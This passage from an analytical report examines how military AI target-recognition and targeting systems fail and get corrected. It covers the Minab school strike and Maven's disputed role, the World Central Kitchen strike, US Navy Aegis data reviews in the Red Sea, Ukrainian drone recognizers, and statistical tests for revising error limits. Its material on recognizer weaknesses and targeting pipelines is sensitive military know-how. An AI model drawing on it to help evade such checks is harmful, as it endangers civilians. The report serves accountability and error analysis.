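If that account is right, a better recognizer or a more cautious manual would not have helped much, because the warning was on the screen and the order to strike overrode it. Some targeting experts have suggested automatically comparing targets with public services such as Google Maps and flagging anomalies for a person to review. This would probably have caught the error at Minab, since the school appeared in public maps and business listings, but it would add another alert to a system whose users had already bypassed alerts.

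Suppose, for illustration, that checking recent imagery takes an analyst two hours per site. A thousand targets would then take 2,000 hours, or five eight-hour days for 50 analysts, and the planning for the war lasted weeks. Finding 50 trained people may have been harder than finding the time. Jack Shanahan, the retired Air Force general who once led Project Maven, the Pentagon's early programme for using AI to analyse imagery, told the Los Angeles Times that targeting had declined as a career during two decades of counterterrorism. He could barely fill the posts as early as 2017. Even so, he saw no excuse for a command that failed to verify its intelligence.

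Another check, called target vetting, tests the accuracy of the intelligence behind a target. American doctrine makes it optional, and public accounts do not show whether Central Command carried it out for the school.

The Pentagon's cuts to its civilian-harm staff removed one chance of catching the error, which predated the cuts, but it is less certain that the staff would have caught it. Former officials told ProPublica that the team would have begun mapping civilian sites months before the war, and AP reported that the cuts had stopped the Center's work on updating no-strike lists. But Bryant also told AP that people at the Pentagon already knew the list was out of date when he worked there, and the 2019 note stayed unconnected throughout the programme's best-staffed years.

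#### Two accounts of Maven's part

Staff plan strikes with Palantir's Maven Smart System, which combines satellite and drone images, radar signals, intercepted communications and other intelligence. It also uses Claude, a language model from Anthropic, to scan and summarize documents. The Arms Control Association's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* cites a White House count of more than 13,000 targets struck in the first 38 days of the war, or about 340 a day. At that pace staff had little time for each target, and people soon asked whether AI had chosen the school.

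In March, officials and former officers mostly said that AI was not to blame for the strike on the Iranian school. The New York Times reported that investigators had looked into the possibility, and that officials thought new technology was unlikely to have caused the error, which they called a common human mistake in wartime. *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* (Albergotti, 2026) gave a fuller account. The base was probably a deliberate target that analysts had chosen long before from intelligence and satellite photographs, and it was on a list that Central Command had maintained for decades. The military used AI mostly to find unknown or moving targets. Human reviewers would have looked at the target again in the last day or two before the strike, and would have requested an automated comparison of old and new images only if something seemed wrong. Albergotti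 argued that software with access to current images or a web search might have prevented the strike.

In September, Bloomberg published a different account, citing people involved in the Pentagon's internal review. According to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026), these sources said that Maven took in the outdated record and recommended the site for attack on the first day. Some Central Command staff trusted its recommendations too much. Maven had also cut the time spent on lists of proposed targets from hours to minutes, and civilian-harm specialists did not assess the site. Chennamkulath's *How an AI-assisted ‘Kill Chain’ led to the Minab school strike* (2026), which also relies on Bloomberg, lists outdated intelligence, a wrong classification, compressed timelines and heavy reliance on AI-enabled systems as connected factors.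 Bloomberg did not report that the software ordered or carried out the strike.

In both accounts the label was wrong before Maven handled it. The accounts differ on whether Maven changed what people did with the label. If the base was already on Central Command's list, planners might have struck the school without any software, just as the CIA's error led to the embassy strike in 1999. Maven could still have mattered by presenting an old record as a fresh recommendation, or by moving it through the process so fast that nobody asked when it was last checked. Bloomberg's sources spoke later and apparently knew more of the evidence. But all the sources are anonymous, and officials who approved the strikes may prefer to blame the software, while those who promoted it may prefer to blame analysts.

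According to Pentagon figures published in 2024 and cited by Air Force Times, Maven correctly identified objects about 60% of the time, against 84% for human analysts. In bad weather or poor visibility, its rate fell below 30%. Those figures are a good reason for a validity limit on Maven's image recognition, but no public account says that it misread a current picture of the school, so retraining its image recognizer would not correct the fault known from Minab. The old database could still harm a learned recognizer if developers used it to label training pictures, because they would be teaching the program that a walled yard with a painted sports field is a military site.

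#### An inquiry that stayed closed

Cohen, in *US military hasn't conducted standard review of intelligence tied to strike*, reported for CNN that analysts finished the first two stages of battle damage assessment within a week and that the results indicated the US had hit the school. In March the Pentagon announced a separate investigation under a general from outside Central Command, who submitted findings in April.

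By early July, nobody had ordered the third stage, in which DIA analysts typically review all the relevant imagery and intelligence. They might have found the 2019 note and other records with the same fault. Cohen's sources said such a review almost always follows a noteworthy strike and could have run alongside the investigation. A U.S. official disagreed, saying that the Pentagon meant the independent investigation to replace the third stage and that the two could not run together. He attributed the delay since April to failures that went back years and involved many layers.

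One of Cohen's sources suggested another motive. In 2025 a third-stage DIA assessment undercut President Trump's claim that American strikes had "obliterated" Iran's nuclear capabilities. The report angered the White House, and the agency's director later lost his job. The suggested motive is unconfirmed, but analysts who remember the episode may well hesitate to volunteer a finding that contradicts an official claim.

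Central Command also let only a handful of officers see the investigators' interviews with people involved in the strike, according to Cohen's sources. American forces were still attacking Iran at the time, and commanders choosing targets could have used the interviews to avoid repeating the error. The secrecy apparently kept the inquiry's findings from other parts of the same military, although such secrecy is usually aimed at the public and allies.

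In June, a Senate defence bill proposed withholding much of the travel money for Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth's office until he handed over unredacted investigations of civilian harm, according to AP's *Senators seek to block Hegseth travel funds until Pentagon releases report* (2026). On 13 July, 25 Democrats in the U.S. Senate (2026) asked for the full findings on the Iran school strike within a week, and a plan for specific corrective actions. The Pentagon answered that the investigation was ongoing (Stewart and Ali, *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike*, 2026).

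A United Nations fact-finding mission concluded in September that there were "reasonable grounds" to believe the United States had committed war crimes in the conflict, according to Global Issues' *UN fact-finding mission on Iran focuses on plight of civilians* (2026). Crust News' *Hegseth Buries the Minab School Report Until After the Midterms* (2026) reports that the mission found the failure to update the database went beyond negligence, and that the State Department dismissed the mission's report as not credible. It also cites Bloomberg's report that the Pentagon's findings had been nearly finished for months and that Hegseth's advisers planned to hold them until after the 3 November elections. On 20 October Hegseth said the investigation was continuing and the results would come out when the time was right, according to *Хегсет* (2026) from RIA Novosti, the Russian state news agency.

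| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 2013 to 2016 | Iran fences the building off from the base |
| 2019 | An analyst notes that the site appears to be a school |
| 28 February 2026 | American missiles hit the school |
| Early March 2026 | The first two stages of damage assessment indicate American responsibility |
| April 2026 | The investigating general submits findings to Central Command |
| Early July 2026 | The third stage of damage assessment has still not begun |
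| 13 July 2026 | Senators ask for the findings by 20 July |
| 14 September 2026 | The UN mission publishes its report |
| 20 October 2026 | Hegseth says the investigation continues |
| 5 December 2026 | 280 days after the strike, no public findings |

Central Command may have corrected the school's record and others like it without announcing it. Public accounts mention no order barring strikes on sites with old records, and they give no date for repairing the link between the databases. The time to restriction and the time to revision are therefore both unknown. Counting from the 2019 note, the error went uncorrected for about seven years before the strike.

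### The World Central Kitchen inquiry

On the night of 1 April 2024, an Israeli drone crew mistakenly struck three cars of World Central Kitchen, an aid group delivering food in Gaza, and killed seven of its workers. The Israeli army released the results of an inquiry four days later.

People watching thermal video misidentified the convoy. The crew saw what they took to be a gunman on one of its trucks. When the cars later drove away from a warehouse, officers concluded that gunmen were in them, and one officer mistook a passenger's bag for a weapon. World Central Kitchen had put its logo on the car roofs, but the drone's camera could not show it in the dark. The group had also cleared its route with the army in advance, but the plan had not reached the people who carried out the strike. As with the note about Minab, one part of the organization had the correct identification but another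 did not.

The army dismissed two officers, a colonel and a major, and formally reprimanded three senior commanders. It found that the strike had seriously violated its orders, and that firing on the second and third cars broke its operating procedures. Because the orders already forbade what the officers did, the inquiry led mainly to discipline instead of a narrower rule. The army also said it would have aid vehicles carry stickers visible to thermal cameras. The stickers address a real limit of the sensor, but only for vehicles whose owners have registered with the army, so an ordinary family's car would look the same as before. The published findings gave no estimate of how often crews mistake bags for weapons at night, the figure needed to set a validity limit for thermal video.

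The Israeli army investigated itself, which was faster but less independent, and World Central Kitchen called for an outside commission. Mark Binskin, a former Australian defence chief who reviewed the case for his government, reported in August 2024 that the strike resulted from mistaken identification, errors in decision-making and serious failures to follow procedures. His review supported the army's main explanation. The comparison with Minab is not entirely fair to the Pentagon, because the Israeli investigators had to reconstruct a few hours within one chain of command, while the American investigators had to trace a record through several agencies and more than a decade.

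The Israeli army also had strong reasons to answer quickly, because the dead included citizens of Australia, Britain and Poland and a dual citizen of the United States and Canada, and their governments demanded an explanation at once. The seventh victim was a Palestinian, Saifeddin Abutaha. If he had been driving alone in an unmarked car, the drone's video would have shown a destroyed vehicle, and the army might well have logged the strike as a success.

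## Combat data loops in the Red Sea and Ukraine

Engineers who review the recordings of every engagement can find wrong labels that no victim has reported. The U.S. Navy came close to reviewing every engagement by its air-defence ships in the Red Sea after October 2023. In Ukraine, drone units and their suppliers exchange video, flight logs and software during the fighting. Most public information about either effort comes from commanders, ministries and manufacturers, who describe improvements in detail but seldom say which errors prompted them.

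### From the ship to the analysts

On 19 October 2023 the destroyer USS *Carney* shot down three cruise missiles that Houthi forces had launched from Yemen. Navy Times reported the following March that the Naval Surface and Mine Warfighting Development Center, the San Diego command that develops tactics for surface ships, then set up a round-the-clock watch to support crews in the region. After an engagement, a crew sends the center its account of what happened, called a "storyboard", and the data recorded by the ship's radars, other sensors and combat system. Specialists from Navy laboratories, Johns Hopkins University's Applied Physics Laboratory and Lockheed Martin, which builds the Aegis combat system, review both. They first send the ship urgent advice on tactics, enemy behaviour and settings, while the Navy's programme office and Lockheed Martin look for faults that a software change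 could fix.

The older system was much slower. At a January 2025 conference covered in TWZ's *Navy Just Revealed Tally Of Surface-To-Air Missiles Fired*, Admiral Kilby recalled mailing Aegis tapes ashore as a young officer on the cruiser *Philippine Sea* and waiting months for the analysis. By then the crew generally could not remember exactly what it had done. Vice Admiral Brendan McLane, who led the Navy's surface forces, said that analysts had needed about 40 days for the first Red Sea engagement and now needed 48 hours, plus a few more for final checks. Five months earlier, in a news report that the Australian Naval Institute (2024) republished, Captain Joseph Baggett, head of the Navy's surface warfare schools, said that getting data off a ship and to the center might once have taken 55 days and could now take 72 hours.

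McLane's interval shrank by a factor of 20 and Baggett's by 18. Neither officer said how many engagements met the faster time. The caseload was manageable, though, since American ships, aircraft and submarines engaged a little over 400 Houthi drones and missiles in the first 15 months, or less than one a day.

### Settings, software and the formal assessment

The quickest corrections were to radar settings. Rear Admiral Wilson Marks, who commanded the center, told reporters that the Red Sea's atmosphere made it one of the world's most difficult areas for radar. Layers of air that differ in temperature and humidity bend radar beams, which can hide real objects and make echoes from land or waves look like targets. These conditions also change within a day. The *Carney*'s captain said that Aegis could perform differently in the morning and the evening, Fabey reported in *US destroyer commanding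 officer touts reach-back support for Aegis operations*. A manual that gave one detection range for the region could therefore be wrong for part of every day.

Defense One's *Shore-based analysts help US warships fine-tune for imminent Red Sea combat* (2025) describes the fastest example of a combat data loop. In November 2024, in the six to nine hours before the destroyer USS *Stockdale* came under attack, its crew used analysis from San Diego at least three times to adjust its radar and tactics. Vice Admiral Brad Cooper, then deputy commander of Central Command, gave this account and called the support a "game changer," but he did not say what the adjustments corrected.

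Crews also adjusted their systems to the enemy they faced. Marks said they might look for the speeds typical of Houthi weapons instead of those of Chinese or Russian missiles. The British board had recommended something similar for Patriot after the Tornado loss. Such a setting reduces false tracks, but it can also filter out a weapon that flies at an unexpected speed. It is therefore valid only against one enemy in one sea, and a ship that sails on to the Pacific has to change it back.

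Software took longer, even though the Navy and Lockheed Martin had set up a process for sending small Aegis changes to ships without waiting for the next major version, which the Navy calls a baseline. Aviation Week (2024) reported that fixes from the Middle East fighting reached the fleet in two weeks to three months. They went to deployed ships first, and engineers later merged them into the baselines. The *Abraham Lincoln* carrier strike group tested at least one set of changes in an exercise beforehand. McLane added that specialists sometimes flew out to a ship to make sure its software was loaded correctly.

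Reviews of combat data begin with an engagement, so a fault that appears on days without one may not prompt a review. The Red Sea data loop was already running when the USS *Gettysburg*, whose identification friend or foe (IFF) system had been failing for weeks, shot down a Super Hornet.

DOT&E, the Pentagon's test office, wrote in its fiscal 2025 report, *Aegis Modernization Program*, that it did not have enough data to judge whether the Baseline 9 series was effective in operations. It expected to report after the Navy finished testing in fiscal 2027, which ends in September 2027. One variant received a secret early report in March 2025, and the public summary calls that variant unsuitable for operations because of low reliability and availability. The same month, the Navy tested another variant on the cruiser USS *Chosin*, a sister ship of the *Gettysburg*. Tracking exercises exposed performance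 problems in Aegis and in the network ships use to share radar tracks, and faults in the *Chosin*'s hull, machinery and electrical systems cut the test period short.

| Step | Reported time |
|---|---|
| Crew adjusts radar or tactics on advice from shore | Hours |
| Analysts review an engagement | 48 to 72 hours, formerly 40 to 55 days |
| Navy sends a software fix to deployed ships | 2 weeks to 3 months |
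| Test office issues a secret early report on one variant | 17 months after the *Carney*'s first engagement |
| Test office assesses the Baseline 9 series | Expected about 3 to 4 years after that engagement |

Settings and advice changed in days while the formal assessment took years, but the table does not prove that a limit known to be wrong stayed in force all that time. The test schedule was not a response to the Red Sea fighting. "Effectiveness" covers the whole combat system, not just identification, and the Navy may have corrected secret manuals without waiting for the test office.

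Four hundred engagements also cannot simply replace a test. Testers choose the targets and know what each one is, but here the Houthis chose what to fire, and much of the wreckage that could have helped identify it sank. The Navy kept changing the software, so engagements in late 2023 and late 2024 may have involved different versions, and a success rate calculated from all of them would not describe any one version.

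### How Ukraine labels its footage

Ukraine records far more engagements than the Navy. In 2022 a group of volunteers, later the Ministry of Defence's Avengers team, trained recognizers on footage from fixed cameras along major roads. CSIS's *Ukraine's Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare* reports that these models became much less useful once Russian forces left northern Ukraine and their vehicles no longer moved freely along roads. The team turned to drone video, in which vehicles appeared at new angles, sizes and resolutions.

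The team wrote common labelling rules that accounted for resolution, season and other conditions. It also set aside a validation set of images that are not used to train any model. For a particular Russian tank, the set includes images of it camouflaged, hidden in bushes and under an anti-drone net. The team found that several small models, each trained on footage from one kind of drone or satellite, were more accurate than one large model. Small models are also quicker to retrain and can run on the cheap chips that drones carry. But each works well on a narrower range of images, so someone has to match the model to the camera.

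In *Ukrainian defense companies to train their own AI models* (2026), Ukraine's Ministry of Defence announced that it had opened a collection of 5 million labelled frames to Ukrainian companies through a platform called Avengers Labs. Most of the frames come from DELTA, the software Ukrainian units use to share video and log targets, and the ministry keeps adding more. A second platform, Brave1 Dataroom, concentrates on enemy drones. Its images cover different weather, times of day and sensors, according to the ministry's *Over 100 Ukrainian companies are already leveraging Brave1 Dataroom*, published in June 2026. A developer could use them to measure how a recognizer's error rate changes between day and night, or between clear air and fog, and write a limit based on the result.

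The ministry's published results are much less specific. It says that an automated system trained on Avengers data processes more than 100,000 drone video streams a month and detects 70% of enemy targets in real time, but it gives no false alarm rate. The 70% figure is compatible with one false label per stream, which would leave analysts more than 3,300 to reject each day, or with one per hundred streams, which would leave about 33. The figure also depends on how the ministry counted missed targets, because a tank that neither the software nor a person noticed cannot be in the total.

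### How often the software changes

Zvook, a Ukrainian network of microphones that distinguishes helicopters, cruise missiles and several kinds of drone by their sound, has one of the fastest documented update cycles. When a new type appears, CSIS reports, the team needs about a week to collect enough recordings for retraining and then updates every station remotely. Zvook has an advantage over attack drones because its stations usually survive the encounter and stay connected.

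Chivers (2025), in The New York Times Magazine, followed the development of Bumblebee, an attack drone from a venture led by Eric Schmidt, the former chief executive of Google. Its software highlights possible targets on the pilot's screen, and the drone can steer itself to the one the pilot chooses. During combat trials that began in the winter of 2024–25, developers logged and analysed mission data, pilots told them what did not work, and units downloaded the updated software. Pilots could also message technicians on Signal. In January 2025 a Bumblebee stopped a moving truck. In April, after more updates, two Bumblebees disabled an armoured vehicle that carried a jammer and heavy anti-drone protection.

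NORDA Dynamics, a Ukrainian company, sells a module that adds similar guidance to other makers' drones. The company was founded in 2024 and reached the fifth version of its software by summer 2025, which suggests a new version every few months. Over that period the distance at which a pilot could hand over control grew from 400 metres to 2,000. KI Insights, the Kyiv Independent's analytical unit, and a manufacturers' association published a catalogue of products that they say evolve almost weekly. The catalogue covers airframes and jammers as well as recognition software, and manufacturers supplied all its data. Both rates could be accurate if most weekly changes are small.

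Updates can also outpace legal review. At a May 2025 symposium described in the Lieber Institute's *Legal Reviews of Autonomous Weapons at the Tactical Edge*, lawyers and engineers discussed a scenario in which an enemy puts tyres on its tanks and the recognizers stop identifying them. Developers write a software update that troops need at once, but states have a duty to review modified weapons. If the updated recognizer learned to treat tyres as a sign of a tank, it might begin to label farm lorries loaded with tyres as tanks, and a review could catch such errors.

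### False locks and unwritten limits

Most drones with terminal guidance have a simpler task than the desert recognizer. The pilot selects an object in the video, and the software keeps the drone heading for it after the radio link fails. The Kyiv Independent compares this to focus tracking in a digital camera. A false lock occurs when the software loses the selected object and follows something else. The pilot can also mistakenly select a civilian van, which the software will then track correctly.

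*The Battlefield AI Revolution Is Not Here Yet* (Institute for the Study of War, 2025) describes a false lock in combat footage from January 2024. A Russian Lancet-3 drone locked onto an armoured vehicle, turned away at the last moment and struck a pile of debris. Outsiders know about the error only because someone published the video.

Public accounts describe no standard form or deadline for reporting a false lock in Ukraine. Pilots tell developers in chats and in person. A Ukrainian marine drone commander said in UNITED24 Media's *Ukraine’s Guerrilla Drone Warfare Is Spurring a US Military Shift* (2025) that some manufacturers had adjusted their drones to his unit's needs, which suggests that others had not. Telling developers directly is much faster than filing an American deficiency report, and the pilot does not have to choose a category. But a message to one company does not warn units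 that fly another company's drone with the same weakness, and nobody is required to count the messages.

Units learn the limits of target recognizers mostly by flying the drones. The commander of Typhoon, a drone unit of Ukraine's National Guard, told Forbes that his tests of one guidance system were inconclusive because the target had to stand out clearly from its background (summarized in Euromaidan Press, 2025). This is in effect a validity limit, but a pilot in another brigade would have to read about it in the news or rediscover it. Serhii, a pilot in the Khartia Brigade, told Chivers that he had tested 15 terminal-attack drones from different makers. Public accounts do not show whether such tests produce a document that other brigades can use.

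Manufacturers publish some figures, usually the best ones. According to CSIS, onboard recognition works at up to 2 km in optimal conditions but averages 1 km in combat. Chivers watched NORDA's software chase a car in daylight, over open fields, with no other traffic. It performed well, but he pointed out that the exercise was simple compared with war. Soldiers can learn to use such systems in 30 minutes to a day, which leaves little time to explain where they fail.

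Advertised hit rates need the same care. A Bumblebee sales pamphlet claims direct hits in more than 70% of autonomous attacks. DroneXL's *Ukraine’s AI Drone Revolution Hits Hardware Reality* (2025) reports that modules from another company, The Fourth Law, raised the hit rate from 20% to 80%, based on preliminary data from one brigade. These figures count strikes on whatever the pilot selected, not correct identifications. The comparisons may also favour the new equipment, because makers can choose who tries it first. Chivers found that Schmidt's team worked with some of the best-managed units in Ukraine. The officer who integrates new technology at Khartia, one of those units, said AI-assisted weapons tended to be brittle and less accurate than weapons under skilled human control.

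### Corrections to Maven

Analysts who use Maven work with stored images, so they can correct a label without losing the recording. The National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency (NGA) supplies Maven's image-recognition models. Its analysts enter what they see in a fixed, machine-readable format, a practice known as structured observation management. In *GEOINT Artificial Intelligence*, NGA aims to convert these entries into training labels more effectively and to increase analysts' feedback to the models. If a model marks a water tanker as a launcher and an analyst enters "truck", the image can become a new training example. NGA lists this as an objective, so the process was probably still incomplete.

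MeriTalk's *NGA Expands Maven AI System in Year of AI, Whitworth Says* reported in 2025 that Maven had more than 20,000 active users, four times as many as in March 2024. Maven's accuracy figure of about 60% dates from 2024, and the growth in users does not show whether its models have improved since. More users can supply more corrections, but they will also disagree about blurred objects. Someone has to settle those disagreements before engineers retrain a model on the corrections, which affect only the next version of the recognizer.

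NGA has also begun to accredit models against common criteria, with a standard model card, and had accredited two by the time of MeriTalk's report. The card is closer to a published validity limit than anything Ukrainian units are known to receive. According to ISS Tracker's *NGA pushes AI adoption as demand grows for always-on intelligence*, a 2026 campaign invites companies to have their models validated in 90 days. If every retrained version needed its own 90-day check, a team could issue only about four versions a year. Zvook's team can retrain weekly, which would allow about 50. If retrained versions kept the old card, the card would soon describe an outdated model.

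### Lost recordings, private software and mixed versions

The destroyer USS *Mason* sent ashore about five terabytes of data from its Middle East deployment. Over a hypothetical, uninterrupted 10-megabit-per-second link, the transfer would take 46 days. To finish in 72 hours, the ship would need about 154 megabits per second, on top of its traffic in orders and intelligence. Relying on the link is also risky. Sam Tangredi, a professor at the U.S. Naval War College, warned in Defense One that a good captain needs a plan for when the technology fails.

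A ship usually survives to send its recordings, but an attack drone destroys whatever it stored. The pilot may have saved video up to the moment the link failed, but terminal guidance is designed for the seconds after that. In an attack near the Russian border that Chivers describes, a Bumblebee lost contact during its dive, and a second drone filmed it hitting a building. Such footage shows where the drone went but not the images its software used to steer, so engineers cannot replay an error. Euromaidan Press reports that jamming brings down at least half of the small attack drones before they reach a target. The flights with complete recordings are therefore mostly those with little jamming, in which the software was least needed.

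Security rules slow the data further. Livingstone (2026) reports in *Ukraine’s deadly AI training platform for drone tech opens to UK companies* that the Ukrainian ministry removes identifying details and delays the release of footage to protect soldiers. British companies can train models inside the platform but cannot download the data. When Russian forces adopt a new kind of netting, a Ukrainian company with contacts in a brigade may see it well before a British company does.

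The British projects also move the technology to a new setting. Antoniuk (2026), in *Ukraine to give Britain access to battlefield data to train AI*, writes that the first product is due to protect a British defence site from protesters and people gathering intelligence. The Avengers data largely covers tanks, artillery, infantry and drones at war. Almost everyone who walks past a British base is a civilian, so an error rate measured on the Ukrainian data would be a poor guide to false alarms there.

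After a false lock, the brigade may have the recording, but the manufacturer controls the software needed to replay it. Ukrainian firms encrypt their onboard software so that Russia cannot copy it from captured drones, which presumably also keeps brigades from examining it. It is less clear who controls the shared data. Brave1 Dataroom runs on software from Palantir, which also makes the Maven Smart System. According to EconoTimes' *Ukraine Gives Vetted Defense Developers Battlefield Data Through Palantir Software* (2026), public releases do not specify data rights or commercial terms, so outsiders cannot tell whether a company that finds a weakness in its recognizer has to share it with the ministry or with competitors whose products may have the same flaw.

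Even a well-documented error may apply to only some of the equipment at the front. By the end of 2025 NORDA had supplied more than 50,000 modules, and X-Drone, another maker, more than 30,000 AI-assisted weapons. Units download updates on their own schedules. GIS's *Eyewitness to war* describes technicians in combat units who assemble and test drones, and CSIS notes that one recognition kit needs manual adjustment for each new type of drone. For example, three software versions on four airframes with two kinds of camera would make 24 combinations, each of which could have different limits.

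The Navy has a milder form of the problem. It planned six successive releases within one generation of Aegis, and ships at sea can receive fixes before the rest of the fleet. But a crew can look up the ship's software version and include it in a report, while a drone pilot who has just lost a target to a false lock may not know which version the drone was running.

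## How many field reports justify changing a limit

Even with saved recordings and known software versions, a brigade must decide whether a few errors are due to chance or are a sign that the published limit is wrong. If the staff narrow a correct limit, crews lose a working recognizer, but if they keep a wrong one, crews keep striking the wrong vehicles.

### Six errors in dust

In an invented example, a recognizer's manual states that in dust, with visibility of at least 2 km, no more than 5% of the vehicles that crews engage because they were labeled launchers will turn out to be something else. In one dusty month, a brigade makes 200 such engagements. The true target is later established in 40 of them, and 6 of those 40 were misidentifications.

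If the staff checked every engagement that looked doubtful and caught every error that way, the rate is 6 in 200, or 3%, which is within the manual's 5% limit. If the 40 engagements they checked resemble the other 160, the rate is 6 in 40, or 15%, three times the limit. If nobody knows how the staff chose the 40, the rate could be anything from 3% to 83%, because all 160 unchecked engagements could be misidentifications.

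The staff can settle the matter by drawing the 40 engagements at random. At a true error rate of 5%, the chance of exactly k errors in 40 is C(40,k) × 0.05^k × 0.95^(40−k), where C(40,k) is the number of ways to choose k engagements out of 40. Adding the terms from k = 6 upward gives about 1.4%, so a recognizer that met its limit would make 6 or more errors in about one month in 70. The limit is almost certainly wrong, but the new figure is much less certain, since the 95% confidence interval for 6 errors in 40 runs from about 6% to 30%.

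### Verification bias

Medical statisticians call this problem verification bias. Doctors usually order the definitive test, such as a biopsy, for patients whose screening result looks suspicious, so a study that counts only those patients misjudges the screening test. *Partial verification bias correction using scaled inverse probability resampling* (Arifin and Yusof, 2025) compares several corrections, including one that Colin Begg and Robert Greenes published in 1983. *Bayesian Methods for Medical Test Accuracy* cites a review that found the bias in 54% of 112 studies in major medical journals.

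A school screening programme in Uganda shows how large the effect can be. In *Operational performance of the 2023 World Heart Federation screening criteria* (Rwebembera, Spaziani and colleagues, 2026), experts re-examined all 522 children whom nurses had flagged for rheumatic heart disease and a random 3,301 of the 10,658 they had not flagged. The nurses had caught 80.3% of the cases among the re-examined children, but only an estimated 60.0% once the researchers allowed for the unflagged children whom nobody re-examined. The first figure was too high because the experts had seen every case the nurses caught but only about three in ten of those they missed.

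The correction is simple when the staff know each engagement's chance of being checked. Suppose the brigade checks all 20 engagements that drew a complaint and finds 5 errors, then checks 20 of the other 180 at random and finds 1. Each engagement in the random group represents nine, so its one error counts as nine, and the estimate is 5 + 9 = 14 errors in 200, or 7%. Dividing the 6 errors by the 40 engagements checked would again have given 15%. *Design-Based Validation Method of EHR Algorithms to Address Partial Verification Bias* (Tang, Blasingame and colleagues, 2026) uses the same weighting to test software that searches medical records. But the brigade's 7% depends on a single error in the random group, and the true rate could be from about 3% to 25%.

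Random checking is inefficient when errors are rare. On the dusty road described earlier, with 20 launchers among 2,000 vehicles, the recognizer labels 1,826 vehicles as trucks, 4 of which are launchers. A random sample of 200 of these "trucks" would contain no launcher about 63% of the time, and the staff would conclude that the recognizer misses none. If the sample contained one, they would estimate nine missed launchers, more than twice the true number. *Statistical methods to correct for verification bias in diagnostic studies* reports that the standard corrections are inadequate in this situation. *Label-Efficient Monitoring of Classification Models via Stratified Importance Sampling* (2026) recommends checking cases at known rates, with higher rates for those most likely to be wrong, and then weighting the results to account for those rates. The brigade could check more of the "trucks"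 that the recognizer had nearly labelled as launchers.

All these corrections fail if the choice of cases to check depends on something nobody recorded. For example, a crew may revisit a wreck because the fire looked wrong for a launcher, but never record that reason. The checks must also be accurate, and overhead video often misses errors, as the Afghan comparison of air and ground assessments showed. If video reveals only half of the errors, then finding 6 in 40 cases means there were about 12, or 30%.

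With learned recognizers, selective checking can even make weak evidence look strong. Schubert, Håkansson and Obermeyer (2026), in *Target Recoverability under Selective Labels*, trained models to detect blocked heart arteries from electrocardiograms, using only patients whom doctors had sent for an invasive test. The models scored 0.74 to 0.77 among tested patients, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Among untested patients they scored 0.38 to 0.48 at predicting serious heart trouble within 30 days, a related but different outcome. Doctors had tested patients with normal-looking electrocardiograms only when something else worried them, such as severe symptoms, so a normal electrocardiogram could be associated with disease in the training data.

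Combat could produce the same pattern. If crews fire on a faint launcher label only when a radio intercept also points to a launcher, faint labels will look reliable among the checked engagements. A crew that then trusts a faint label without an intercept will often be wrong.

### A test that can stop early

Staff who wait for a fixed number of checks may wait longer than they need to. *A Review of Sequential Analysis* (Wojton, Medlin and colleagues, 2020) traces the alternative to a captain in the Navy's Bureau of Ordnance, the office that had defended the Mark 14 torpedo. He wanted a rule, set in advance, for ending a firing trial early once the result was clear. W. Allen Wallis and Milton Friedman worked on the idea at Columbia University's wartime Statistical Research Group, then took it to their colleague Abraham Wald. According to *Lessons from World War II Statisticians* (Conversable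 Economist, 2020), Wald at first doubted that such a test could beat the existing ones, but two days later he telephoned to say that it could.

Wald's sequential probability ratio test compares two possible error rates and updates a score, starting from zero, after each checked engagement. For example, the staff might compare 5% with 15% and accept a 5% risk of a wrong decision in either direction. A misidentification is three times as likely at 15% as at 5%, so it adds ln(0.15/0.05) = 1.10. A correct identification is slightly less likely at 15%, so it adds ln(0.85/0.95) = −0.11. The staff restrict the recognizer when the score reaches ln(0.95/0.05) = 2.94, keep the limit when it falls to −2.94, and otherwise check another engagement. Offsetting one error takes about ten correct identifications, and three errors at the start are enough to restrict the recognizer.

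In the dust example, 6 errors and 34 correct identifications give a score of 2.81, just below the threshold for a restriction. If the sixth error had come by the 38th check, the score would have crossed that threshold.

At a true rate of 15%, the score rises by an average of 0.15 × 1.10 − 0.85 × 0.11 = 0.07 per checked engagement. It ends at 2.94 in 95% of runs and at −2.94 in the rest, which averages 2.65. The test therefore takes about 2.65 / 0.07 = 38 checked engagements on average. A fixed-size test with the same risks needs about 90.

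| True rate | Average checks | Engagements if the staff check one in five |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 52 | 260 |
| About 9% | 71 | 355 |
| 15% | 38 | 190 |

These averages are slightly low because the last check usually moves the score past the line, not exactly to it. The test takes the most checks on average when the true rate lies between the two rates it compares.

People would die while the staff waited for the number of engagements in the last column of the table. At a true rate of 15%, crews would misidentify about 28 vehicles during the 190 engagements. If the staff checked the results after each engagement, they would reach a decision after about 38 engagements and 6 misidentifications.

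Wojton and colleagues found that the Pentagon had underused sequential tests in recent years. Test plans often fix the number of trials early, and scoring one trial can take longer than the gap before the next. Scoring delays would affect a field unit too. If a brigade makes five engagements a day and each check takes ten days, crews will make another 50 engagements while they wait for one result. Without a sequential rule, looking at the figures repeatedly makes a false alarm more likely. Five evenly spaced looks with an ordinary 5% test raise the chance to about 14%.

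### The price of lifting a restriction

It takes more evidence to clear a recognizer than to suspect it. Testers need 59 trials without an error to be 95% confident that the error rate is below 5%. A recognizer with a 5% error rate would have a 0.95^58 = 0.051 chance of completing 58 trials without an error, and a 0.95^59 = 0.048 chance of completing 59. If one error occurs, testers need 93 trials in all, and if two occur, they need 124.

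Wald's test would accept the 5% figure after 27 correct identifications in a row, fewer than half the 59 needed to make any error rate above 5% unlikely. Those 27 make 5% much more plausible than 15% but leave 7% or 8% quite possible.

A good recognizer can easily fail the stricter test. A recognizer with a 1% error rate has only a 55% chance of completing 59 trials without an error, and one with a 2% error rate has a 30% chance. Testers who want to lift a restriction on a good recognizer should therefore plan for more than 59 trials.

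The trials also have to resemble the conditions the new limit will cover. *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control* (2026) makes this a condition of any claim about a fielded system. Fifty-nine trials in light haze provide little evidence about performance in thick dust. Assuring performance separately for three dust densities at three ranges would take 9 × 59 = 531 trials. If testers need only one overall figure, they can weight each condition's results by how often crews will meet it, as *Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains* (2026) proposes for test cases that do not match real use.

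Staff can design a restriction so that it supplies some of these trials. An order that requires a second source in dust can leave the recognizer running and have crews record its label beside the second source's identification. Crews then collect evidence, including on vehicles they decide not to strike, without firing on the label alone.

### When the counts mislead

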